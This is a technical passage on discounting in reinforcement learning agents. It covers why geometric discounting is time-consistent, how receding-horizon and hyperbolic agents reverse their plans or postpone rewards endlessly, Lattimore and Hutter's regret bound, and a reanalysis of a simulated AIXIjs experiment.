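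Callender replies that being open to exploitation need not make an agent irrational. Someone who discounts at 5% a year, except for a single year at 4.99%, can in principle be exploited, but only by a trader who knows about the deviation and is waiting for it. An agent with good reason to think there is no such trader has little to fear. Also, only people who actually reverse their preferences are at risk. Someone who takes $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were delayed by a year, loses nothing if they still want to wait when the year is up.

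Preferences can also change for good reasons. Callender once preferred chocolate ice cream to coffee ice cream and no longer does, and few people would call that irrational. One possible reply is to apply the standard only to agents whose underlying preferences stay the same. The premise then remains plausible, but the standard excludes anyone whose discounting itself changes for good reasons, as it may when people grow older.

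A different objection to consistency starts from concern for one's future selves. Sáez-Martí and Weibull consider an agent that values its present reward u_0 and also its total welfare in later periods, U_1, U_2 and so on, where each U includes concern for the periods after it. Suppose the weights on future welfare fall geometrically:

U_0 = u_0 + α U_1 + α² U_2 + α³ U_3 + …

A reward at step 2 raises U_2, which counts directly with weight α². It also raises U_1, which has weight α and includes U_2 with weight α, so this adds another α². The reward's total weight is therefore 2α². Similarly, a reward at step 3 has a total weight of 4α³. With α = 0.4, the weights on rewards are 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. They drop by more than half at the first step and by a fifth at each later one, so the discount is sliding but not geometric, and the agent is inconsistent.

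An agent's weights on rewards are geometric only if it gives weight γ to its welfare in the next period and no direct weight to its welfare after that. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a properly forward-looking agent must take account of its overall well-being in all future periods, and that such an agent is necessarily inconsistent. Their argument shows that inconsistency can come from concern for the future as well as from impulsiveness. A geometric discounter still gives indirect weight to the welfare of its distant selves, because their welfare is part of the next self's welfare.

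The case for time invariance is weaker, because calendar dates often matter. Someone who expects to be dead by 2080 has a good reason to care less about personal rewards that year, and the reason doesn't depend on when they consider it. Group decisions give another reason to drop the premise. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two people who share the same consumption and discount geometrically, with factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The planner's discount weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps are the averages 1, 0.7 and 0.53, which are not geometric. If the planner weights the two people equally at every step, its discount is time-invariant but its plans are time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal prove that such a planner is consistent only if each person's weight changes in proportion to that person's discount factor. After one step, the more patient person here would have about 64% of the total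 weight.

Millner and Heal illustrate the choice between time invariance and time consistency with 60-year-old twins who receive equal parts of an inheritance. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns after ten years sees only two sisters with equal claims, so the planner transfers some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A time-consistent planner leaves the money where it is, and Millner and Heal expect most people to find this fairer. They consider time invariance more plausible as a description of successive generations, where the people alive at each time decide afresh.

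Callender has tried to justify both premises by appealing to temporal neutrality, the old philosophical idea that the timing of a benefit shouldn't matter in itself. This can mean that where the present falls on the calendar shouldn't matter, which gives consistency, or that the calendar date shouldn't matter, which gives time invariance. Together, consistency and time invariance imply stationarity and geometric discounting. But neutrality about calendar dates is plausible only if it applies to the date itself and not to what happens on it. To test whether Strotz cares about the date of his birthday champagne for its own sake, one would have to move his birth, his friends' visit and everything else to another date. Callender doubts that anyone can separate pure time preferences from the rest in this way.

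Callender prefers a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, who counts the importance of a date as part of the value of what happens then. On this view, champagne is worth more on a birthday than on another day, and any remaining discounting depends only on delay. This saves the premise but makes the conclusion much weaker. Any list of positive calendar weights w_t can be written as γ^t × (w_t/γ^t), and the factor in brackets can become part of the value of the reward. Every consistent agent with positive weights then counts as a geometric discounter, whatever γ we choose. In Lattimore and Hutter's setting this isn't possible in general, because the environment determines the rewards and none of them may exceed 1, while the factor in brackets grows without limit for power discounting.

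Stationarity has little appeal of its own. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. They want wine today because they had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but they don't want it in ten days because they will have some in nine. Their preferences are not stationary, but their later self will agree with them about every date. The post concludes that Halevy's definition of time invariance has a hidden assumption that the value of a good doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. This is a fair criticism if the definitions apply to goods such as wine. It doesn't affect Lattimore and Hutter's result, because their weights apply to rewards and the reward for a glass of wine may depend on the whole history, so a geometric discounter can have these tastes.

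In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) builds the best case he can for geometric discounting, then rejects it and concludes that other kinds of discounting are often rational. Smartt (2022) replies that Callender gives too little reason to reject one of the premises, that preferences about time shouldn't be arbitrary. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts that if discounting is rational at all, then non-geometric discounting is too, but holds that a rational agent wouldn't discount for time. Consistency can't settle whether a rational agent would discount, because it allows γ = 1 wherever total reward is finite and also allows a γ so small that the agent cares about almost nothing beyond the present step.

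## Receding horizons: endless postponement and what it costs

An agent with a receding horizon gives equal weight to the rewards of the next H steps, counting the present one, and no weight to anything later. The cutoff stays the same distance ahead for the agent's whole life, so one more reward comes into view at every step. With H = 3, the first three selves have these weights:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
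|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second self | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third self | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio condition fails at the cutoff because each self gives weight to a step that the self before it ignored. For any H of 2 or more, this leads to strict reversals, as it did for the list 1, 1, 0, 0, …, where H = 2.

### An offer that keeps improving

In the earlier example, an agent can accept an offer only once, and the offer is worth k/(k+1) at step k. An agent that doesn't discount has no optimal policy here. An agent with a receding horizon has an optimal policy at every step, but if it switches to the new one each time, it can end up with nothing.

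Suppose H = 2. At step 1, accepting immediately is worth 1/2 and accepting at step 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent waits and plans to accept at step 2. At step 2, the horizon includes step 3, when accepting will be worth 3/4, so the agent waits again. At every step k, the agent compares k/(k+1) for accepting now with (k+1)/(k+2) for accepting at the next step. The second is always larger, so the agent always plans to accept at the next step and never accepts. Lattimore and Hutter present this as an example of the worst behaviour that time-inconsistent discounting can produce. Hutter's earlier paper, *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), used almost the same environment to show that a moving horizon can make an agent change its mind.

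A longer horizon doesn't help. At step k, the agent counts rewards up to step k + H − 1, and the offer is best at the last of these steps. If H is at least 2, that step is still in the future, so the agent waits. With H = 1,000, the agent at first plans to accept at step 1,000, and it follows this plan for 999 steps. At step 1,000 it waits again, because it now counts rewards up to step 1,999. Only the most short-sighted agent, with H = 1, gets any reward, because it ignores later offers and takes 1/2 at once.

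An agent with a fixed lifetime that ends after step 1,000 avoids endless postponement, even though its first self has the same discount vector as the first self with H = 1,000 and makes the same plan. Its later selves all have the same last step, so the agent accepts at step 1,000 and receives 1000/1001.

A geometric agent also accepts. With a factor of γ, the self at step k prefers the next offer to the present one when

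γ (k+1)/(k+2) > k/(k+1)

which is the same as

(k+1)² < 1/(1−γ)

The offer improves by less at each step, while waiting one step always discounts the reward by the same proportion. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 10, so the agent waits at steps 1 and 2 and accepts at step 3. This matches its original plan, since under the weights γ^t, accepting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525. A more patient agent waits longer but still accepts. With γ = 0.999, it accepts at step 31 for a reward of 31/32.

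| Discount | Plan at step 1 | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding horizon, H = 1 | accept at step 1 | accepts at step 1 | 1/2 |
| Receding horizon, H = 2 | accept at step 2 | never accepts | 0 |
| Receding horizon, H = 1,000 | accept at step 1,000 | never accepts | 0 |
| Fixed lifetime, m = 1,001 | accept at step 1,000 | accepts at step 1,000 | 1000/1001 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | accept at step 3 | accepts at step 3 | 3/4 |

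These are the outcomes for naive agents. An agent with H = 2 that foresees its own later choices accepts at step 1 or step 2.

The total failure depends on the offer improving forever. If the offer expired after step 100, an agent with H = 2 would accept it at step 100, when there was nothing left to wait for, and receive 100/101, more than the geometric agent's 3/4. Short-sighted planning can therefore lead to patient behaviour, which is good or bad depending on how the wait ends.

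### Which horizon to choose

Hutter had been looking for a suitable horizon since his first work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to act in any computable environment. He called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains that a fixed horizon at the end of the agent's lifetime is correct if that lifetime is known. It usually isn't, partly because people decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs. A fixed end date also rules out studying the agent's long-run behavior, since time can't pass that date. Geometric discounting has no end date but introduces another arbitrary timescale of 1/(1−γ) steps.

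Removing the horizon leads to a different kind of postponement. In Hutter's example, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", √l consecutive days of work entitle the agent to l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. Alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would give it only about 73 days off. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first, and in the limit of an infinite life it works for ever and gets no reward.

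A receding horizon of 110 days prevents this particular failure. After 11 consecutive days of work, the agent has earned 121 days of holiday, which is longer than its horizon. Taking the holiday then gives a reward on every day within the horizon, and no other plan can beat that, so the agent can't keep working forever. The improving offer is harder for it because waiting one more step always brings a slightly better reward within the horizon and gives up nothing that the present self counts.

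Letting the horizon grow with age doesn't solve the problem if the agent still weights everything before the cutoff equally. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, warns that a cutoff at step k² can lead to very poor performance. In the offer environment, such an agent accepts only when its cutoff is the current step. With a cutoff of k², that happens only at step 1, so an agent that misses the first offer waits forever. Power discounting also makes the agent look further ahead as it ages, but it keeps the ratios between the agent's weights fixed.

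A learning agent has another reason not to look too far ahead. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter points out that AIXI's predictions are reliable only over periods much shorter than its past experience, and an infinite horizon always extends beyond them. He suspected that the distant, unreliable predictions would have little effect on the agent's choices, but he had no proof. He was also unsure whether the choice of horizon matters much, as long as it is large enough, or is a central problem for any system that plans.

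### A bound on the regret

Most inconsistent discounts are less extreme than a receding horizon. A geometric agent whose computer rounds its weights slightly differently at each step is inconsistent too, and one would hope that this costs it little. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it does. They measure the cost by the regret, which is the value the first self loses, by its own discount vector, when the naive policy replaces the committed plan:

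regret = V*_{d^1} − V^{naive}_{d^1}

Both values are taken from the start, and V*_{d^1} is the value of the committed plan. They also need a distance between the discount vectors of two selves, which they define by adding up the differences between the weights on all steps that both selves have yet to reach or are just reaching:

Δ(d^k, d^j) = Σ_{i ≥ max(k,j)} |d^k_i − d^j_i|

Now choose a small number ε ≥ 0, and let t be the first step from which no policy can expect to collect more than ε in value, by the first self's weights. If ε is positive, such a step always exists in an admissible environment. The theorem is that

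regret ≤ ε + Δ(d^1, d^2) + Δ(d^2, d^3) + … + Δ(d^{t−1}, d^t)

Only changes between successive selves up to step t matter. Selves after step t may disagree completely with the first self, because by then almost nothing that the first self values is left.

The proof moves from the committed plan to the naive policy one self at a time. Let π_k be the policy that follows the naive policy before step k and then follows the plan of the self at step k for ever. π_1 is therefore the committed plan. Let R_k be the expected reward sequence of π_k, let R be that of the naive policy, and write a·b for the sum of the products a_i b_i. The regret has two parts:

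(R_1 − R)·d^1 = (R_1 − R_t)·d^1 + (R_t − R)·d^1

In the second part, π_t and the naive policy act identically before step t, so only the rewards they collect from then on can differ. Because of how t was chosen, this difference is worth at most ε to the first self.

For the first part, replace the first self's weights with the second self's and account for the difference:

(R_1 − R_t)·d^1 = (R_1 − R_t)·(d^1 − d^2) + (R_1 − R_t)·d^2

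The policies π_1 and π_t take the same first action, so their rewards can differ only from step 2 on, and by no more than 1 at each step. The first term on the right is therefore at most Δ(d^1, d^2). In the second term, π_2 can replace π_1. Both take the same first action, and from step 2 on π_2 follows the best plan by the weights d^2, so R_2·d^2 is at least as large as R_1·d^2. This leaves

(R_1 − R_t)·d^1 ≤ Δ(d^1, d^2) + (R_2 − R_t)·d^2

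The last term has the same form as the starting one, with the second self in place of the first. Each repetition of the argument adds one distance, and the final remaining term is (R_t − R_t)·d^t, which is zero.

The proof in the extended paper compares each π_k with the naive policy instead of with π_t. It ends with the claim that (R_t − R)·d^t is at most ε. But the choice of t limits only what the first self can still value, and the self at step t may value much more. In the offer environment with H = 2 and ε = 0, t is 3 and the term is 4/5, because the third self plans to accept at step 4. Comparing with π_t avoids this, so the theorem is correct as stated. In Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 version, the bound had an extra term Δ(d^1, d^t), which covers the gap but weakens the bound.

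If every self has the first self's weights on the steps still to come, all the distances are zero and so is the regret. But the distances depend on the scale of the vectors. The geometric weights of any two successive selves are exactly 1 apart when written as γ^(t−k), although the selves never disagree, and zero apart when written as γ^t. Scaling a later self's vector changes neither its choices nor the regret, so the best scale is the one that gives the smallest bound.

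The bound is very good for rounding errors. Suppose each self's weight for step i differs from 0.9^i by at most a millionth of its size. Adding up the distances gives a regret of at most 0.00016, while the first self's weights add up to about 9.

The theorem is of little use for receding horizons. Successive selves differ only in the one step that enters the horizon, so each distance is 1. With H = 2, the first self values nothing from step 3 on, and the bound is Δ(d^1, d^2) + Δ(d^2, d^3) = 2. The actual regret in the offer environment is 2/3, since the first self expected 2/3 and gets nothing. For general H the theorem's bound is H, but a simpler argument gives H − 1, because the committed plan and the naive policy take the same first action and the first self can therefore lose only the rewards after step 1.

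An agent with a receding horizon of H steps can lose almost H − 1 in total reward. Suppose that H = 10 and that accepting an offer at step k brings a reward of 1 − 0.1^k at each of nine consecutive steps, starting at step k. Accepting at the next step always brings nine slightly larger rewards, all within the horizon, so the agent never accepts. At step 1 it plans to accept at step 2 for a total of 9 × 0.99 = 8.91, but it receives nothing. Environments of this kind can bring the regret for a receding horizon as close as one likes to its limit of H − 1. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which environment makes the regret largest for a given discount matrix in general.

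### Cutting off a geometric discount

Many planners can't avoid a moving cutoff, because they can compute only N steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that would be consistent with unlimited computing power. It has a single list of weights d_1, d_2, d_3, … with a finite sum, but at step k it uses only the weights for steps k to k + N − 1 and treats the rest as zero. Successive selves then differ only in the weight on step k + N, so

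Δ(d^k, d^{k+1}) = d_{k+N}

The first self still counts step N, so with ε = 0 the theorem's t is N + 1, and the bound is

regret ≤ d_{N+1} + d_{N+2} + … + d_{2N}

The extended paper sets t = N and sums the weights from N to 2N − 2. Both indices are slightly off, but the conclusion still holds because the weights have a finite sum, so the bound goes to zero as N grows. For the geometric weights 0.9^t, the bound is about 2.04 at N = 10 and 0.046 at N = 50. The most value the first self could get is about 5.9 at N = 10 and 9.0 at N = 50, so the guarantee is weak for a ten-step search and strong for a fifty-step one.

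This regret is calculated with the first self's shortened vector, but a designer will usually care more about the full discount. Measured by the full weights, the loss can exceed the bound by at most the total weight that the first self ignores, d_{N+1} + d_{N+2} + …, which is about 3.14 at N = 10 and 0.046 at N = 50.

Sometimes a planner with regret does better than one without it. In the offer environment, a geometric agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only two steps ahead first plans to accept at step 2, for a value of 0.540. At step 2 it can see step 3, so it changes its plan and accepts at step 3 instead, for 0.547 by the full weights, which is the best possible result. Its regret is still 0.540, because the first self's shortened vector gives step 3 no weight. The change of plan corrects an error caused by the agent's limited search. With a search depth of 3 or more, the agent plans correctly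 from the start and has no regret.

The same agent with equal weights would wait for ever, so the moving cutoff alone doesn't cause the failure. It also depends on how much weight lies near the cutoff. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of a geometric discount's remaining weight as log ε / log γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 this is 44 steps at every age, so a search of that depth always covers 99% of the remaining weight. A power discount's effective horizon grows with age, so the search would have to keep getting deeper.

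Engineers have a similar result for planners that recompute an H-step plan at every step and carry out only its first action. In a Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, the loss is at most proportional to γ^H times the largest error in the value assumed at the cutoff. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites this result and warns that performance gets worse as γ approaches 1, and that the choice of the value assumed at the cutoff is critical even though the error shrinks exponentially with H. Lattimore and Hutter say that the effect of a cutoff on a single decision was well known, and that their example shows the errors don't build up badly over time.

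### How close the regret can come to the bound

Lattimore and Hutter show that the regret can come close to their theorem's upper bound. For any t and any small enough α > 0, they construct an environment and a discount matrix for which the regret is (t − 2)(1 − α) and the bound is t − 2 + 2α.

In the construction, no self cares about the reward at its own step. The self at step k gives weight 1 to every step after k and before t, except that the self at step t − 1 gives weight α to step t and nothing else. With t = 4 the vectors are:

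| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second self | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third self | 0 | 0 | 0 | α |
| Fourth self | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can leave its path at any step k from 2 to t − 1 and then receives 1 − α^(k−1) at that step and at every later one before t. If it never leaves, it gets a single reward of α at step t. The first self plans to leave at step 2, which brings t − 2 rewards of 1 − α. But the second self gives no weight to the reward at step 2. Leaving one step later forfeits only that reward and slightly increases the rest, so the second self waits, and each later self waits for the same reason. The self at step t − 1 stays on the path for the final α, which is worth nothing to the first self. With t = 12 and α = 0.01, the first self loses 9.9, and the bound is 10.02.

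An agent in this example loses everything that its first self hoped for, and its successive selves are far apart. The two-option environment shows that the bound can also be accurate when the selves nearly agree. Suppose the first self gives weights of 1 and 0.9 to steps 2 and 3, the second self gives them 1 and 0.99, the third self gives step 3 a weight of 0.99, and no self values anything after step 3. The distances between successive selves add up to 0.09. If the agent can have 0.989 at step 2 or 1 at step 3, its first self plans to take the early reward, which it values at 0.989. The second self waits for the later one, which the first self values at only 0.9. The regret is 0.089, almost exactly the bound.

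### Fixed-depth search in games

Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them a receding horizon. Lattimore and Hutter remark that these programs still rarely seem to suffer from serious inconsistency. They presume that most strategic games don't reward players the way the improving offer does.

In Hutter's work on AIXI, an agent that knows the rules and plays a series of n-round games against a perfect opponent will play every game perfectly with any horizon of at least n, because the horizon always covers the rest of the current game. As the horizon moves forward, it includes more of the later games, but the present move doesn't affect them, so the agent has no reason to change it. When the agent only predicts a sequence that its actions can't influence, even H = 1 is enough, because each prediction affects only the reward for that prediction.

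Chess programs can't search to the end of the game from most positions, so, as Hutter notes, designers add a heuristic reward at the last step of the search that estimates how good the position is. This estimate replaces the zero that a receding horizon would give to everything beyond the cutoff. If it were exact, the program would choose the same moves as one that searched to the end, wherever the cutoff fell. Errors in the estimate can bring postponement back. For example, a program that rates all won positions equally has no reason to win now if its search still finds a win after waiting a move.

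## Hyperbolic discounting and reversals as a reward comes near

A receding horizon causes changes of plan because rewards keep crossing its cutoff. A hyperbolic discount has no cutoff, but its selves disagree about how to weigh any two future steps. The self at time k gives step t the weight

d^k_t = 1 / (1 + κ(t − k))

With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. At a delay of x steps, the ratio between one weight and the next is

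(1 + κx) / (1 + κ(x + 1)) = 1 − κ / (1 + κ(x + 1))

The subtracted fraction shrinks as x grows, so the ratio rises towards 1. With κ = 1, putting off an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but putting off a reward 30 steps away reduces its value by only 1/32. A sliding discount is consistent only if this ratio is the same at every delay. Here the ratio between two fixed dates falls as the dates approach, so the agent becomes less willing to wait for the later one. The same weights cause no inconsistency if the designer ties them to calendar dates.

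The summable version that Lattimore and Hutter suggest has an exponent β above 1:

d^k_t = 1 / (1 + κ(t − k))^β

The one-step ratio is then the old ratio raised to the power β. It still rises with delay, so the agent remains inconsistent. With κ = 1 and β = 1.01, the first ratio is 0.497 instead of 0.5. The sum of the discount weights is finite, but an agent would have to look roughly 10^200 steps ahead to cover 99% of it. With β = 2, 61 steps are enough.

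### The point of reversal

Suppose the agent can have a reward r after x steps or a larger reward R after x + δ steps. With β = 1, it prefers the larger one when

R / (1 + κ(x + δ)) > r / (1 + κx)

Multiplying out gives (R − r)(1 + κx) > rκδ, which is the same as

x > rδ / (R − r) − 1/κ

For $100 and $110 one day apart, with κ = 1 per day, the right-hand side is 10 − 1 = 9 days. The agent plans to wait for the $110 as long as the $100 is more than nine days away, but prefers the $100 once it is less than nine days away.

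| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.17 | $110 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 8 | 11.1 | 11 | $100 |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | $100 |

A smaller κ brings the reversal closer to the payment. If κ is below 0.1, there is no reversal, because the agent waits even when the $100 is due immediately. A larger κ moves the reversal further away, but never beyond 10 days, so whatever its κ, the agent plans to wait if the $100 is more than 10 days off. A geometric agent would wait at every delay if its daily discount factor were above 100/110 ≈ 0.91, and at no delay if it were below.

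Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Here rδ/(R − r) is 20 × 21 / 30 = 14 days. If such a person discounts hyperbolically, κ must be above 1/14 per day, and their preference must switch less than two weeks before the $20 is due.

With an exponent β, the condition for waiting becomes

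x > δ / ((R/r)^(1/β) − 1) − 1/κ

A larger exponent β makes the agent switch earlier. With κ = 1 again, it switches from the $110 to the $100 about 19.5 days before the $100 is due if β = 2, and about 30 days before if β = 3.

### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The other common form is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with the weights

1, bγ, bγ², bγ³, …

Here γ is a constant factor per step, and b, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every reward that isn't immediate. (Economists usually write β and δ for b and γ.) *Available discount functions*, from the documentation for the tempodisco software package, attributes this form to Laibson (1997) and the hyperbolic one to Mazur (1987). The weights 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 that Sáez-Martí and Weibull derived from concern for future welfare are quasi-hyperbolic, with b = 0.5 and γ = 0.8.

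The one-step ratio is bγ for the first step and γ for every later one. The agent therefore reverses its preference only when the earlier reward becomes immediate. For rewards one step apart, this happens if r/R lies between bγ and γ. *Time preference* compares a choice between $100 now and $110 next week with the same choice put off by a week. Suppose b = 0.8 and γ = 0.95 per week. A week in advance, the $100 is worth 76 and the $110 about 79.4, so the agent plans to wait. When the $100 is due, it is worth 100 and the $110 only 83.6, so the agent takes the $100.

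A hyperbolic agent can change its mind many steps before a reward arrives, whereas a quasi-hyperbolic agent does so only at the last step. The length of a step also matters more in the quasi-hyperbolic model, because everything within the current step counts as immediate, whether the step is a day or a month.

### Do people discount hyperbolically?

Psychologists have fitted hyperbolic weights to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an economics working paper, cites a large literature in which people discount money hyperbolically, but acknowledges that critics question whether choices about money measure time preference at all. One reason for doubt is that people who can save or borrow don't have to spend money when they receive it. Another weakness is that most of the evidence comes from answers given on a single day, which Halevy avoided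 by questioning the same students twice.

Even an agent that doesn't discount can choose as if it did so hyperbolically. Suppose a perfectly patient agent can't observe the value of a future reward and has to estimate it by imagining the outcome. The imagined value is right on average, but it has a normally distributed error whose variance s·x grows in proportion to the delay x. Suppose also that the agent initially expects values to be normally distributed around zero with variance v. Its best estimate is then the imagined value multiplied by

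v / (v + s·x) = 1 / (1 + (s/v)x)

This is a hyperbolic weight with κ = s/v. The agent may still reverse its choice as a reward approaches, but only because better information has improved its estimate, so the reversal isn't time-inconsistent.

Discount functions are also hard to identify from what people buy. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) proposed a test of whether a consumer's purchases fit those of a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who foresees their own later choices. *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) shows that the test is too lax, so passing it doesn't establish that a consumer discounts this way.

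### Reversals in a simulated agent

With an artificial agent, the experimenter chooses the discount function and can read the agent's plans. Lamont and colleagues set out to reproduce the theory of general discounting in a simulation, which they said nobody had done before. They added support for arbitrary discount functions to Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a program that runs general reinforcement learning agents in a web browser. Their agent, AIμ, knew its environment exactly, so learning could not cause it to change its plans.

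In this environment, the agent could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps in a row to receive 1,000. If it took the 4 partway through, it lost all progress. Each run lasted 200 steps. An agent that always worked earned 33,000, and one that always took the 4 earned 792.

The agent planned by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each action, it simulated thousands of possible futures up to a fixed depth and averaged the discounted rewards that followed each action. Within a simulation, it usually chose the action a with the highest score

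V′(ha) / (m(r_max − r_min)) + C √(log T(h) / T(ha))

V′(ha) is the average value found so far for action a after history h, m is the search depth, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. T(h) is the number of times the search has visited h, and T(ha) is the number of times it has tried a there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and C sets its size.

| Discount | Values tested | Depth m | C | Simulations per action | Inconsistent actions |
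|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, β = 1 | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 200, all at κ = 1.8 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | 7 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0 |

Power discounting needed a smaller bonus and more simulations because its weights t^(−β) become very small as the agent ages. In theory, multiplying all of a self's weights by the same positive number does not change its choices. But in this search, the bonus stays the same size while the values shrink, so it eventually hides the differences in value between actions.

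Lamont and colleagues compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier, because the later parts of a plan, near the search cutoff, were unreliable.

The geometric agents always took the 4 with γ up to 0.4 and always worked with γ of 0.6 or more. With γ = 0.5, the agent switched between the two. The power agent took the 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated between taking a few 4s and working for a stretch, and finally worked all the time. Its total reward was 15,412. Lamont and colleagues attribute this shift to the agent's effective horizon, which lengthens with age.

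The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 made the same plan at every step: take the 4 once, work for six steps, then take the 4 three more times. The last three 4s appear only because the search didn't reach the next 1,000. The agent therefore never started work, and Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". The offer in the previous section led to endless postponement because it kept improving, but here the reward stays at 1,000.

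### Do the weights explain the results?

The full paper and the conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues give opposite results for the other hyperbolic agents in the experiment. In the paper, agents with κ below 1.8 always took the reward of 4 and those with κ above 1.8 always worked. In the abstract, this is reversed. The abstract is more likely to be right, because a larger κ makes an agent less far-sighted.

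Neither version fits the stated formula. With κ = 1.8 and β = 1, the 1,000 is worth 1000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100 to an agent that starts work immediately, while ten rewards of 4 are together worth about 9. The table gives the exact values of the agent's main options over the ten steps of its search, along with their values for an exponent of 3.

| Plan at κ = 1.8 | Value with β = 1 | Value with β = 3 |
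|---|---|---|
| Work now, then take the 4 four times | 101.1 | 1.01 |
| Take the 4 once, work, then take the 4 three times | 89.5 | 4.61 |
| Take the 4 every time | 8.9 | 4.26 |

With β = 1, an exact planner starts work immediately. With β = 3, its best plan is the one Lamont and colleagues observed, and because it has the same weights and options at every later step, it postpones the work forever. At κ = 1.8, any exponent β between about 1.8 and 3.1 gives this plan.

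Errors in the search are another possible explanation, and the results for geometric discounting suggest that the search undervalued work. An exact planner would switch from taking the 4 to working at about γ = 0.36, but the simulated agent still took the 4 at γ = 0.4. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent wavered at γ = 0.5 because the two options were close in value, but after discounting, the 1,000 was worth 31 and the 4s only 8. The search may have undervalued work because it averages over simulated futures, and the agent loses the whole 1,000 in any future where it stops working even once.

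This error doesn't seem large enough to explain the hyperbolic results. With the same search settings, the geometric agent with γ = 0.6 always worked, and its weights made the 1,000 worth 78 and the 4s about 10. With κ = 2 and β = 1, the 1,000 is worth 91 and the 4s about 8.5, which favors working more strongly. Yet according to the abstract, that agent always took the 4. If the full paper's version is right instead, the same problem arises for the agents with κ below 1.8, because the 1,000 is worth even more to them. The simulator may therefore have used steeper weights than the formula gives with β = 1.

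An exponent of 3 doesn't explain everything either, because with it an exact planner postpones the work at all eleven values of κ, not just at 1.8. From κ = 2.4 upwards, its best plan is to take the 4 twice before working. One step later it takes the second 4 as planned, but now plans to take a third before working. Each action matches the plan made one step earlier, so the test detects no inconsistency, although the agent never works. A count of zero in this experiment therefore doesn't prove that an agent keeps to its plans.

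The power agent's behaviour doesn't follow from its formula either. With β = 1.01, the 1,000 is worth 164 at step 1 and seven rewards of 4 are worth about 10, so an exact planner would work from the start. A steeper power discount can produce the reported change in behaviour. With β = 4, an exact planner takes the 4 at steps 1 and 2 and works from step 3 onwards, as it planned at step 1. But β would have to be about 100 for the agent to keep taking the 4 for 100 steps, so the lengthening horizon is unlikely to explain why the simulated agent waited so long.

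In the experiment, a simulated agent postpones work for ever under a discount meant to be hyperbolic, and the calculation with β = 3 shows that exact planning can lead to the same behaviour. By the first self's own weights, the loss is small. Over the ten steps it can see, it expects 4.61 and gets 4.26, a regret of about 0.36 when calculated from unrounded values. Over the whole run, however, the agent earns 792 when it could have earned 33,000.

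## Consistent discounts that are not geometric

Receding-horizon and hyperbolic discounting cause preference reversals when the agent measures delays from the current time step. An agent avoids this by always using the same list of weights, w_1, w_2, w_3, …, with each weight assigned to a fixed time step. These weights need not be geometric. Fixed-lifetime and power discounting both use such a list, and hyperbolic discounting can too if its weights are fixed in the same way.

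### Fixed lifetime

With a fixed lifetime, w_t is 1 before step m and 0 from step m on. The agent gives a future reward the same weight at every step before it arrives, so its preferences over future rewards stay consistent. Its horizon shrinks as it ages, since at step k only m − k steps still count, and at step m − 1 only the current reward does. If the agent is still running at step m, every policy has value zero, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

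The designer therefore has to know the lifetime in advance. Suppose the designer sets m = 100 and at step 60 decides to let the agent run until step 200. The agent gave step 150 no weight before the change and full weight after it, so it may drop a plan that would have used everything up by step 99. Extending the lifetime by one step at every step would turn the fixed lifetime into a receding horizon, which can lead the agent to postpone endlessly.

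If the lifetime is uncertain, the weights can be the probabilities that the agent is still running. Suppose it will stop after step 99 or after step 199, with equal probability. Then w_t is 1 up to step 99 and 1/2 from step 100 to step 199. An agent that reaches step 100 knows it has the longer life, so its weights on all the remaining steps double. Their proportions stay the same, so the agent keeps to its plan. This doesn't work if news about the lifetime can arrive early, or if people decide how long to run the agent based on its performance. In those cases, the designer can make shutdown part of the environment, with no reward after it, and leave the weights at 1.

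### Power discounting

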